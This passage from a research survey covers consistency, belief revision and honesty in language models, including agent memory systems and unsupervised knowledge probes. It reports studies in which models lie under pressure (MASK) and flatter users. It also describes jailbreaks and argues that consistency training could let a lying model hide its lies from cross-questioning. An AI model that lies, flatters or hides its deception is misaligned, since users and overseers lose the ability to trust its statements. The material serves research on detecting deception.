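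Myakala and colleagues report a trade-off like the one in Belief-R. GPT-4o was the best at tracking justified changes (0.83, against Claude's 0.74) but scored lower than Claude on resistance to drift (0.61 against 0.81). The evidence for a general trade-off is weak, because the two scores tend to rise together across all seven models, with a correlation of about 0.5. The drift measure is also hard to interpret. Its formula multiplies the change in the model's estimate by the change in the user's actual view, and the user's view should barely change when there is no new evidence. The conversations were also written in advance, so the models could not influence the user.

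The distinction matters for the success postulate, which requires accepting all new information. Almeida and Casals list this requirement among the main criticisms of the AGM theory. It does no harm in a logic puzzle, because the puzzle's author has decided that the new statement is true. The high success scores in *AGM-Bench* are therefore hard to interpret outside puzzles, since a chatbot that agreed with every user would also score well.

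BeliefTrack tests more directly how models respond to pressure, using three kinds of irrelevant message. None of them changed the evidence, so the correct list stayed the same. Appeals to authority misled the untrained models most. Messages that reinforced the model's own answer usually came next, and time pressure or emotional appeals had less effect.

A program can keep the success postulate if it treats the user's belief as the new information. When a user insists that the shop is closed, the program can always accept that the user thinks so. It then decides separately whether the shop is closed, based on how reliable the user is, as in the non-prioritized forms of revision. BeliefTrack makes this distinction easy by labeling in advance what counts as evidence. In ordinary conversations, as Xu and colleagues warn, corrections come mixed with preferences, doubts and emotions, and a model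 that learned to filter out too much could ignore a user who was right.

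## Kumiho: an agent memory built on AGM revision

In most of the tests above, a model receives all its evidence in one conversation. But an agent, a language model that carries out tasks over many steps using tools, may work for the same client for months. It starts each session with an empty context and unchanged weights, so whatever it should remember from earlier sessions has to be stored outside the model, usually in a database. A program searches this memory for entries that resemble the current request and adds the best matches to the context.

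A longer context is not a full substitute for structured memory. Young Bin Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, points out that an agent's history can run to tens of millions of tokens, and that the computation needed to process a context grows with the square of its length. A plain sequence of text also has no structure to mark that one statement has replaced another. Even access to every stored fact may not be enough. In Wang and colleagues' tests of Tether, an agent that read its whole store of separate facts still published 25% of the items that had failed for indirect reasons.

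Conflicts arise because the search retrieves entries that resemble the question. If a client asked for warm colors in January and cool ones in March, both entries match a question about colors, and the older one may rank higher. Overwriting the old entry avoids this but loses the history. In the tests of PACMI by Wang and colleagues, a method in which a model rewrote the memory in place answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, compared with 95% to 100% for methods that kept the old entries.

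### Versions, tags and links

Park's system, Kumiho, keeps every entry and changes only which ones count as current. Each subject has an item, such as "color preference", with a series of saved versions called revisions. These versions never change. A tag such as "current" points to one version, and the program can move the tag to another. The agent's beliefs are the contents of all the tagged versions, so they form a belief base rather than a belief set.

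Links record how versions are related. A "supersedes" link runs from a new version to the one it replaces, and a "depends on" link runs from a decision to something it relies on. A search called AnalyzeImpact follows the links to find everything that depends on a changed version, up to ten links away by default.

Park's main example is a client who changes their mind about colors.

| Step | Color preference | Palette |
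|---|---|---|
| First session | "Warm tones" is current | "Earth-tone palette" is current and depends on "warm tones" |
| The client says they now prefer cool tones | The program saves "cool tones", links it to "warm tones" with "supersedes" and moves the tag | No change |
| The agent runs the impact search | No change | The search lists the palette as possibly affected |
| The agent reviews the list | No change | The agent saves a new palette or keeps the old one |

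"Warm tones" stays on record after the second step but is no longer a belief. The program also logs each time a tag moves, so a person can look up what the agent believed on a given day, or undo a mistaken change by moving the tag back.

Between the second step and the last, the agent believes both that the client prefers cool tones and that the project uses an earth-tone palette. Doyle's system would have labeled the palette OUT as soon as its only justification failed. Kumiho only flags it, and only if somebody runs the search. In the worked example the agent decides whether to revise later decisions, although Park writes at one point that changes reach them "automatically".

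Flagging makes sense for a palette, since the client might still like it. It is riskier for security checks. When Wang and colleagues showed their agent the dependency links instead of withdrawing the affected results, the agent was less safe and used more tokens. Withdrawal can also be fast. The program that He and colleagues built to check conversations processes a retraction in less than a microsecond, even after 2,000 turns.

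### Who decides that two memories conflict

The database does not detect conflicts. When the agent saves a memory, it supplies a title, a summary and a few other fields, and the language model normally chooses which existing item to revise. Park describes this choice as one the agent makes before the formal operation. If the model files "cool tones" under "color preference", the new entry replaces "warm tones", but if it creates a new item called "client's taste", both preferences stay current.

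A maintenance routine called Dream State may catch some of these cases later. A language model reviews memories in batches of about 20, recommends which to retire and suggests new links. The program retires at most half of the reviewed memories in one run and, by default, none tagged "published", the tag for approved entries. These limits reduce the damage from a bad recommendation, but the program still relies on the model's judgment. Park does not claim that a whole batch of such changes satisfies the AGM postulates.

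### What the proofs cover

Park offers proofs that Kumiho satisfies five of the AGM postulates for revision: success, inclusion, vacuity, consistency and extensionality. Two more proofs concern Hansson's relevance and core-retainment postulates for belief bases. Under both postulates, a believer who gives up *p* may lose another belief only if that belief helped to entail *p*.

The proofs use a logic whose basic statements have three parts, such as (color preference, summary, "cool tones"), and are logically independent of one another. The logic is deliberately simple because Giorgos Flouris and colleagues showed in 2005 that the richer logics behind many knowledge databases cannot satisfy the AGM postulates. Park acknowledges that, as a result, it cannot express a rule such as "at most one active preference per topic".

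Independence makes some of the proofs almost trivial. Two basic statements are equivalent only if they are identical, so extensionality holds automatically, but it doesn't help when a model words the same preference in two ways. No set of basic statements can be inconsistent, so a base containing both "warm tones" and "cool tones" would count as consistent.

The same independence undermines the proof of vacuity, the postulate that revision keeps old beliefs that are compatible with the new one. In this logic, "cool tones" is compatible with "warm tones", so Kumiho should keep both, but it drops one. Park's example therefore violates a postulate that the paper claims to prove. A rule that the two preferences exclude each other would solve the problem, but Kumiho's belief base can't include such a rule because it holds only basic statements.

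The proofs of Hansson's postulates also have a gap. Kumiho gives up a belief by removing the tag from every version that contains it, which also removes anything else stored in those versions. If one version records that the client prefers cool tones and wants invoices on Fridays, giving up the color preference also removes the belief about invoices, which never supported that preference. Park argues that the loss is relevant because the two beliefs were stored together, but the postulates require the removed belief to contribute logically to the one being given up. The postulates do hold if every version contains a single belief, which Kumiho supports but does not require by default.

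Park rejects recovery, the postulate that giving up a belief and then accepting it again restores all the original beliefs. If the client's preference for cool tones returns, Kumiho saves it as a new version, and the belief about invoices does not return. Park considers this correct because the old version is still in the archive and a person can deliberately restore it. But if every version contains only one belief, nothing else is lost and recovery holds. Recovery fails only when the proofs of relevance and core-retainment also fail.

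Kumiho has not been shown to satisfy superexpansion and subexpansion, the two postulates about learning a conjunction. Proving that it does would require something like an entrenchment ordering. Park suggests ranking preferences by how recent they are, facts by how much evidence supports them, and inferences by a language model's confidence, but has not shown that these can be combined into one ranking.

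### Evidence from the developer's own tests

Park's company, Kumiho Inc., sells the system as a cloud service, and nearly all the evidence comes from Park's own tests. Kumiho passed all 49 tests of compliance with the seven postulates. Some were designed to be difficult, for example by making ten quick changes to one item or using separate items called "color" and "colour". The tests show that the software carries out its operations as designed, but not whether the design satisfies the postulates or whether a language model would choose the right item to revise.

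LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, includes 446 questions about things the speakers never mentioned. Kumiho correctly declined to answer 97.5% of them. Park credits belief revision, arguing that the memory contains nothing invented for the model to repeat. However, the scoring only checked for refusal phrases, so a system that refused every question would have scored 100% on these questions. Kumiho did answer other questions, and its F1 score of 0.447 on the remaining 1,540 was higher than its competitors' published overall scores. But as Park acknowledges, LoCoMo does not require a system to notice contradictions or replace old beliefs.

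LoCoMo-Plus is harder because the question shares no wording with the memory it depends on. In one of its 401 cases, Joanna mentions she has quit sugar, and much later says she has been enjoying all kinds of new desserts. Kumiho scored 93.3%. The best earlier result was 45.7%, from a Gemini model that could read the entire conversation. When the group that built the benchmark repeated Kumiho's test, they got a score in the mid-80s, according to Park.

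Most of this advantage probably comes from better search. When Kumiho saves a memory, a language model writes three to five imagined future situations in which the memory would matter, and the search can match those too. An earlier version that lacked this and two other retrieval aids scored 61.6% on 200 cases. Park also warns that language models helped write the benchmark, so it may favor a method based on a model's predictions.

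### Correct entries, wrong answers

Kumiho failed on 27 of the 401 cases. In six, the search found no relevant memory. In the other 21, the right memory was in the context, but the answering model didn't use it or made something up. The paper's abstract, however, attributes all the failures to fabrication. In Joanna's case, the answer mentioned that she had quit sugar but then gave a made-up recipe for dairy-free ice cream, in keeping with the cheerful tone of her message. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the stronger GPT-4o as the answering model raised the overall score from about 88% to 93.3% without any change to the memory.

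The search can also return a belief that the agent has given up. A user told Kumiho that their favorite color was blue, and two days later that it was now black. Kumiho moved the tag correctly, but a search for "favorite color" returned both entries and ranked blue above black, with scores of 4.70 and 3.27. The agent's prompt instructs the model to prefer the newer entry, so the final step of the revision depends on whether the model follows that instruction.

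Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested how often this step fails. Their benchmark has 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier memory outdated without contradicting it openly. For example, a user says that they cycle to work every day, and months later that they have broken a leg. Three questions follow:

- A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work.
- A question with a false premise asks for a bike maintenance plan, since the user rides every day.
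- A practical question asks for a commuting plan for the week.

In half of the scenarios, both remarks are about the same thing, such as where the user lives. In the other half, a change in one part of the user's life affects another, as with the broken leg. The table shows the share of correct answers for the same-subject scenarios before the slash and for the indirect ones after it.

| System | Direct | False premise | Practical | Overall |
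|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| LightMem, a memory system using GPT-4o mini | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem, the researchers' own memory system using GPT-4o mini | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

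Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognized that a memory was outdated when asked directly, but often went along with a question that assumed the memory was still true. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better, though size alone may not predict how much better. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), a follow-up to *STALE*, compared models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights and reports an effect of stale memories that reverses as models get larger.

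LightMem's records trace the problem to the step where it saved the new remark. On questions with a false premise, its search found the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but 99% of the answers in those cases were still wrong. When saving the remark, LightMem also retrieved the outdated entry for comparison in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. Kumiho, which Chao and colleagues did not test, leaves the same decision to the agent's model.

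CUPMem makes a model check old memories whenever new information arrives, including memories about other subjects that the information might affect. If a user mentions a broken leg, for example, the model checks memories about commuting. It then keeps each memory, replaces it, marks it as outdated, or records that the current state is unknown, which is a form of contraction. CUPMem greatly improved responses to direct questions and false premises, but only 32% and 43% of its practical answers were right.

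### Agents that use truth maintenance

PACMI does more than Kumiho when a memory changes. If a hotel sells out, PACMI marks the memory that the hotel had rooms as superseded, the recommendation based on it as needing verification, and the booking decision as historical only. It answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best competing method. Most of the benefit came from a separate check for outdated premises, and accuracy fell to 83% without it. Turning off the step that passes changes on to dependent memories raised errors only from 3 to 11, which was not statistically significant. Each case had just six earlier memories, so the answering model usually received the new fact anyway.

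*Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) uses de Kleer's assumption-based system to coordinate agents that diagnose faults from monitoring data. The agents submit nogoods and conclusions with their supporting observations, and a program tracks which combinations of observations support each conclusion. To stop labels from growing exponentially, the program limits a label to 64 environments and an explanation to six basic observations. The method preserves valid conclusions and removes contradictory ones only if people have written accurate rules for the system under diagnosis, which is easier to do for a machine than for a client's color preferences.

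*AutoResearch* compares its record of evidence with working implementations of both Doyle's and de Kleer's systems. The record matches them exactly only for simple justifications without OUT-lists. It contains no nogoods, so it can be used to withdraw a claim that has lost its evidence, but it doesn't show which claims conflict.

### Stored memory and operative context

*Operative Contexts*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that tests of memory should measure more than what an agent can recall. It distinguishes stored memory from the operative context, which is the information that guides the agent's behavior. It uses the term "silent contextual misalignment" for cases where outdated or misapplied information guides an action without the user's knowledge. For example, an agent might include cycling in a commuting plan because of a memory from before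 the accident, without the user ever learning that it relied on that memory.

The paper proposes letting users inspect and correct the operative context. Kumiho already has a dashboard for browsing stored entries, their history and their links. The dashboard would help a user who found "warm tones" still marked as current. But in Joanna's case, it would show a correct entry about sugar, and the user would still have to work out why the agent had offered an ice cream recipe.

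## Does coherence make a model more honest?

Solvers, training methods and memory systems can all reduce the number of contradictions in a model's answers, but consistency alone is only weak evidence that the answers are true. If *n* statements have no logical connection to each other, all 2<sup>*n*</sup> ways to label them true or false are consistent, and only one matches the facts. With ten statements, that is one in 1,024. Rules that connect the statements reduce the number of consistent labellings. If each of the ten statements implies the next, only 11 remain, but ten of them still contain an error.

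The same limit applies to lies. A model that believes one of the 1,024 sets can assert any of the other 1,023 without contradicting itself. Consistency can therefore help identify truths or lies only when combined with something else, such as outside evidence.

### Searching for truth by its logical structure

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out what a model knows without relying on its answers or on labels from people. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. They expected few other features of a model's activations to behave this way. The method has four steps:

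1. A program turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No".
2. It records the model's activations at the end of each text.
3. It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word alone no longer separates the two groups.
4. It trains a probe that gives each text a probability of being true, *p*<sup>+</sup> for the "Yes" text and *p*<sup>−</sup> for the "No" text.

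Training reduces the average of this loss over all the questions:

L = [*p*<sup>+</sup> − (1 − *p*<sup>−</sup>)]<sup>2</sup> + min(*p*<sup>+</sup>, *p*<sup>−</sup>)<sup>2</sup>

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second part rewards confidence. It is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero.

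Suppose a probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.1 for the question about cats. Its loss is 0 + 0.01. A reversed probe, which gives "Yes" 0.1 and "No" 0.9, has the same loss. The two probes' losses also match on every other question, so a consistent probe that is right about everything has the same loss as its reversal, which is wrong about everything.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the loss does not determine which side means "true". In their tests, they calculated accuracy both ways and kept the higher figure. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the true side. If A is true and B is false, "A and B" is false. A reversed probe would label A false, B true and "A and B" true, but a conjunction cannot be true if one of its parts is false.

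The method averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (corrected for a tendency to favor one answer) and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt in another test, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Although this suggests that the answers concealed knowledge, the prompt may simply have confused the model, because correctly answered questions had a similar effect. The researchers did not test models that were actively lying.

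The reversed probe is only one of many wrong probes with a perfect score. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can produce one. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and do the opposite for all the others. Its loss would be zero. For 100 questions there are 2<sup>100</sup> probes of this kind, one for each consistent way to answer them.

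The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In one, a model read movie reviews and the probe was meant to separate positive reviews from negative ones. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes separated the two words perfectly instead. When they added a line about what someone called Alice thought of the review, the probes identified Alice's opinion. In a subtler version, Alice disliked capitalism, so she gave wrong answers about companies but not about other topics. Almost half of the probes then gave her wrong answers about companies and correct answers on other topics.

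A probe trained on correct labels worked well throughout, so the activations contained the right information. An instruction-tuned model was more resistant and clearly followed Alice's opinion only when she repeated it several times. Consistency also seems to have contributed little to the original results. A method that doesn't use consistency, and only finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most, made similar predictions. That method had scored 70.1% in the tests by Burns and colleagues.

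Adding more logical requirements might stop a probe from tracking a random word, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would stop one from tracking Alice's opinion. They conjecture that a model benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people when it predicts text from the internet, and that those beliefs may be as consistent as the model's own. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features before training the probe, but this helps only if the most prominent remaining feature is knowledge.

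### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of labels that contains few contradictions and in which the model can predict each label from the others. The score of a labeled dataset *D* is

U(*D*) = α · P(*D*) − I(*D*)

P(*D*) is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each label given all the others. I(*D*) is the number of contradictions, and α sets their relative weight.

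One of the paper's examples has four claims: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests for it, and the reverse of each. Since a claim and its reverse cannot both be true, there are four consistent ways to label them. Two of these apply a single standard throughout, one favoring honesty and correct code and the other favoring lying and cheating. Logic alone can't determine which of these two is right. The model favors the first because it learned in pre-training what people mean by "harmless".

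The program starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. It repeatedly picks an example, has the model label it in light of the others, and fixes any contradiction this causes. It always keeps a change that raises the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it. Finally, it fine-tunes the model on the labels. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of contrast-consistent search and of fine-tuning on labels from outside the model.

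| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximization | Labels from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Checking solutions to math problems (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | Not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% |

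The outside labels for Alpaca came from individual annotators and contain mistakes. For the other tasks they were the correct answers.

The blog task also shows that consistency does not guarantee accuracy. Five people labeled pairs of posts, and their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate. In another test, Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun. The method did no better than guessing because nothing in pre-training connects a poem's quality with mentioning the sun.

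Logical consistency had a limited role. Without it, the program almost always gave every Alpaca example the same label, but its TruthfulQA results were only moderately worse. Wen and colleagues therefore mostly credit the requirement that labels predict each other. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues disagree. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), they found that enforcing consistency and feeding the model's predictions back to it as examples helped most. A method with only these two parts closed 83% to 100% of the gap between a model with no examples and one with many correct examples in its prompt. Even examples with random labels closed 53% to 93%, so much of the improvement came from showing the model what kind of task it had.

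Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the consistency check for TruthfulQA used the correct answers. It required the program to give two replies to a question the same label if their true labels matched, and different labels if they didn't. One question is about the biggest European city that is not a seat of national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers. The check forced the program to accept all four or reject all four, so once it recognized one as wrong, it had to reject the others. The 90.9% is therefore probably too high. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the original code on Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

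These tasks were also easy because truth was the most prominent difference between the examples. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested several kinds of probe and a method related to internal coherence maximization that needs less compute. When the prompt for a math problem mentioned that somebody agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. When they asked for the factual correctness of political statements, the labels from nearly every method matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts. The methods' labels also had about as much confidence on political values as on math. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct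 answers to compare with.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for both the successes and the failures. It proves that making a model's behavior more coherent improves accuracy when the pre-trained model already approximates the process that produced the data well. On this account, the information about what is true comes from pre-training, and increasing coherence only brings it out.

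### Whether agreement is evidence of truth

Philosophers debated whether coherence justifies beliefs long before language models existed. Laurence BonJour defended the view that it does in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), though he later abandoned it. He argued that if a person's beliefs stay coherent for a long time while new observations keep arriving, the best explanation is that they are mostly true.

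Agreement among witnesses shows when the idea works. Suppose one of ten people stole a bicycle, and each is equally likely to have done it. A witness names the thief with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the nine innocent people at random. If *m* independent witnesses all name Carol, the probability that she did it is

*r*<sup>*m*</sup> / (*r*<sup>*m*</sup> + 9 × [(1 − *r*)/9]<sup>*m*</sup>)

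With *r* = 0.3, this probability is 30% with one witness, 62% with two who agree and 86% with three. Agreement among three unreliable witnesses is therefore strong evidence. But if the second and third witnesses merely repeat the first, the probability stays at 30%. If all three are guessing, so that *r* = 0.1, it stays at 10% however many agree.

Most sets of beliefs fit together more loosely than three identical reports, so a general argument needs a way to measure coherence. BonJour's argument also requires that a more coherent set of reports always be more likely to be true, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), proved that no measure can guarantee this, even when the sources are independent and somewhat reliable. Bovens and Hartmann respond by ranking only some sets by coherence.

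Language models do not meet the favorable conditions in these proofs. All of a model's answers come from the same weights and training text, so they are like testimony from witnesses who have talked to each other. REFLEX had this problem because its beliefs and rules came from one model.

### Comparing a belief with a statement made under pressure

The MASK benchmark, by Ren and colleagues, tests honesty by comparing a model's answer to a neutral question with what it asserts when it has a reason to lie. The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples covering six kinds of situation, which are listed in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025).

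| Kind of pressure | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Known facts | A tourist office instructs its chatbot to promote Sydney as the capital, and a visitor asks what the capital is |
| Facts given in the situation | Private instructions reveal that a toy failed a safety test and tell the model to reassure customers |
| Doubling down | The model has already claimed that Sydney is the capital, and the user asks whether that is right |
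| Fabricated statistics | A user wants figures to prove that a diet works, and there are none |
| Continuations | A user supplies half an article that makes Sydney the capital and asks for the rest |
| Disinformation | A user asks for posts about an election fraud that never happened |

When the instructions supply the fact, the benchmark skips the neutral question and assumes that the model believes what it has just read.

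Many leading models that scored well on older truthfulness tests lied often on MASK. Those tests use neutral questions, so they mostly measure whether a model knows the answer. Ren and colleagues also found that simple changes to a model's activations while it was writing could make it more honest.

MASK is itself a consistency test, since it compares a model's answers to two prompts about the same fact. It can detect a lie because only one prompt gives the model a reason to lie, so the researchers treat the answer to the other as the model's belief. A model that gave the same false answer to both prompts would count as honestly mistaken.

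### Whether a reported belief guides behavior

The neutral answer is a good standard only if it reflects something that also guides the model's other behavior. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models with three kinds of problem: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who the werewolf is in a game of hidden roles, and how a social science experiment turned out. They used 16 prompts for each case, some asking how likely something was and others asking for a decision.

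For many of the decisions, the correct choice depended on the probability in a known way. If missing a sick patient is *r* times as bad as an unnecessary test, the model should order the test when the probability of disease is above 1/(*r* + 1). With *r* = 2, the threshold is one in three. A bet that wins two points if the patient is sick and loses one otherwise has the same threshold.

Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers about a case by a single number, the model's degree of belief. This worked well for the most capable models. The belief inferred from some answers predicted which of two cases would get the higher answer to another prompt 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single stated probability had more than 90% of this predictive power. In weaker models, the stated probability predicted answers less well, and the same decision could change when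 the prompt described it as a bet. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' finding that stated confidence was unreliable in small models.

The results support MASK's assumption that capable models have beliefs researchers can elicit. But none of the 16 prompts gave the models a reason to lie. If a model concealed its real estimate and based every answer on the same false one, its answers would fit a single number equally well.

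Beliefs also varied between conversations. In a further test on two models, Smolin and Wilder let each model reason about a case several times and then asked for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers depended on the preceding reasoning. A model that answers differently under neutral and pressured prompts may therefore sometimes have reached a different conclusion rather than lied. Asking each question several times, as MASK does to establish a belief, reduces the risk of mistaking such a change for a lie.

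Models can also act against what they report without any sign of deceit. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, as it moved through a grid to collect a key and open a door. They estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its activations and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move, given those beliefs, minus the expected value of the move the model made. If going right is worth 1.0 and the model goes up, which is worth 0.4, the gap is 0.6.

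Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. The gap shrank by a similar amount when they counted only the steps where the probes had identified the position correctly. In three cases the researchers selected, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then moved in that direction. It had nothing to gain by walking into a wall, so a mismatch between a report and an action does not by itself show dishonesty.

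These estimates are rough. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves in new positions before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Okcu and colleagues also studied the reasoning more directly by interrupting the model at various points and making it choose a move. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the text. When the model later stated a decision, it usually did so hundreds of tokens after its choice had settled. Written reasoning can therefore read as if the question were still open when the model, if interrupted, would already give its final answer.

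### Consistent statements that are still absurd

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that a sentence such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is absurd to assert, even though it contains no contradiction, since it can be raining without the speaker believing so. It is absurd because a person who asserts something presents it as what they believe. A program that checks only for logical contradictions would accept the sentence.

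*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 language models recognize the problem. Like people, the models generally rated such sentences less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than contradictions. They also took the situation into account. When a student was only reading a line from a worksheet and adding a comment, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points for models that reasoned first and 40 points for those that didn't.

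However, the models do not seem to reach these judgments by working out what the speaker believes. Suppose Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but doesn't believe it. Most of the models judged that she would not say "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe that". But when told that somebody had said it, many of the same models considered her situation a likely explanation. Claude Haiku and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in their reasoning in more than 89% of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. The study asked about Robin, so it does not show whether models hold their own assertions to the same standard.

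Repairing an answer can put a system in the situation described by Moore's paradox, where a speaker asserts something while believing the opposite. After REFLEX rejects "spiders give live birth", it answers that they do not, but its frozen model still classifies the statement as true. An accurate report would be "Spiders do not give live birth, but my model believes that they do". The solver does not detect this conflict because none of its constraints connects the answer with the model's belief.

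Restricting the system to assertions the model believes would prevent the mismatch, but it would also prevent the solver from correcting any mistakes. The system could instead disclose the correction, for instance by stating that the model's first answer conflicted with its other answers. Whether an undisclosed correction is dishonest depends on who makes the assertion. If users attribute the answer to the system as a whole, the frozen model's belief may not matter to them.

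### What cross-questioning can expose

The best argument that coherence promotes honesty is that lies are hard to maintain. Someone who claims that Sydney is Australia's capital also has to give false answers about where parliament sits and where foreign ambassadors live. One advantage of questioning a language model rather than a person is that each question can be asked in a separate conversation. Unless the conversations share a memory, the model cannot look up its other answers and has to reconstruct the same false story each time.

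Suppose each related question has a 10% chance of exposing a contradiction in a lie, independently of the others. Twenty questions would then have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>) of exposing at least one. But if an honest model has a 5% chance of contradicting itself on each question, twenty questions would still have a 64% chance of producing a contradiction. A contradiction is therefore a reason to investigate, but to treat it as evidence of lying, we need to know how often honest models contradict themselves on the same questions.

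*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) measured something close to this by repeatedly asking models the same questions, chosen so that a contradiction would be hard to excuse. The test clearly distinguished leading commercial models from models fine-tuned on a narrow subject, which contradicted themselves more. This suggests that repeated questioning can reveal attitudes that training has instilled only superficially. The test did not measure lying, though, and the authors warn that a model with few contradictions is not necessarily coherent. The choice of questions may also have favored the commercial models, whose training covers similar ground.

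Consistency training uses the same comparison to change a model. Google DeepMind's study *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) examined irrelevant cues in prompts. Some lead to sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's opinion whether or not it is right. Others are jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The researchers took the model's own response to a prompt without the cue and trained the model to respond the same way when the cue was present. A second version trained the model's activations to match instead of its words.

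The training made models less sycophantic. Training on the words protected better against jailbreaks than training on the activations, but training on the activations caused almost no additional refusals of harmless requests. The study measured these effects but not honesty, so the link to honesty rests on an argument. A model that knows the right answer and gives a wrong one to please the user is asserting something it does not believe. If its answer to the neutral prompt expresses its belief, training it to repeat that answer under pressure should make it more honest.

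### How consistency can hide a lie

The choice of target matters in that argument. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" to a neutral question and "Sydney" under pressure. Training that only penalized the disagreement could teach it to answer "Canberra" both times or "Sydney" both times, since either would remove the contradiction. The semantic loss likewise accepts any change that satisfies a rule. The DeepMind method avoids this by using the neutral answer as the target, but if that answer is false, the model will repeat it more reliably.

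A model that answered "Sydney" both times would also pass MASK and any cross-questioning that covers only the capital. More thorough questioning would catch it if its answers about parliament still implied Canberra, but deductive closure training and similar methods are designed to remove such inconsistencies. Developers who apply them to a lying model could remove the evidence of its lying. Nobody has measured this risk directly.

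Some evidence suggests that models can sustain the kind of false story this would require. Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents that gave a false oven temperature for baking, and the models kept to it across many tasks. But the models may have believed it, so this does not show that a model can stay consistent about a claim it recognizes as false.

An experiment could test whether training for consistency makes a model more honest or makes its lies harder to detect. Researchers could choose facts that a model demonstrably knows, train it to deny them only when it has a reason to, and check that cross-questioning exposes the lies. They could then train the model for consistency and repeat the questions. If the contradictions disappeared and the model returned to the facts it knew, consistency would have made it more honest. If they disappeared and the denials spread to questions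 where it had no reason to lie, the model would be lying more, and cross-questioning would no longer expose it.
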